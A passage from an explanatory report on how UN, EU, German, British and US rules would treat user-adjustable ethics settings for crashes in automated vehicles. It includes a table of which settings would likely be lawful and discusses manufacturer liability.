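Regulation 185 requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply this standard, with no one method preferred. The standard is useful for everyday driving because examiners have long experience of judging it, but it is much less useful in the tunnel case, where careful drivers might well disagree about what to do.

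Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027 (Transport Committee, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026). Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier act.

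The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles, on which consultation closed in September. Under these principles, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. Cars should also minimise risk to their occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A setting that strongly favours passengers would probably fail this last requirement, though a mild preference might pass because the draft does not define "disproportionate".

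In the United States, where Waymo and Tesla run driverless taxis, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires that if a car's driving system fails, the car must reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The law doesn't address who should bear the risk if a crash is unavoidable.

### Which settings would be lawful?

None of the crash rules described above mentions settings that users can change. The table gives the most natural reading of what each rule would allow if a manufacturer offered such settings.

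| Crash setting | Germany | EU | UN | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the passengers first | No | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Put people outside the car first | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Save the greater number | Disputed | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Spare the young before the old | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the German and EU rules, an ethical knob could therefore run from 0 to 0.5 but no higher. The table's "probably" for putting people outside first is most reliable when the user travels alone, because a user with other passengers would be putting their lives at risk too.

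The British draft is harder to turn into a number because it depends on how much a setting raises the risk to a whole group of people, which a regulator would have to measure across many trips.

A setting that chooses a scenic or low-emission route would raise few legal problems anywhere, as long as the car obeyed traffic law. A setting that gives cyclists more room should also be acceptable, unless it endangers someone else.

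These rules do not divide responsibility as Soltanzadeh and colleagues propose. They don't require manufacturers to offer ethics settings or users to choose them. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the car is free of unreasonable risk, and the British draft makes a regulated company responsible for keeping to the safety principles. A manufacturer that offered an ethics setting would probably remain responsible for every option it allowed, so it has little legal reason to offer one.
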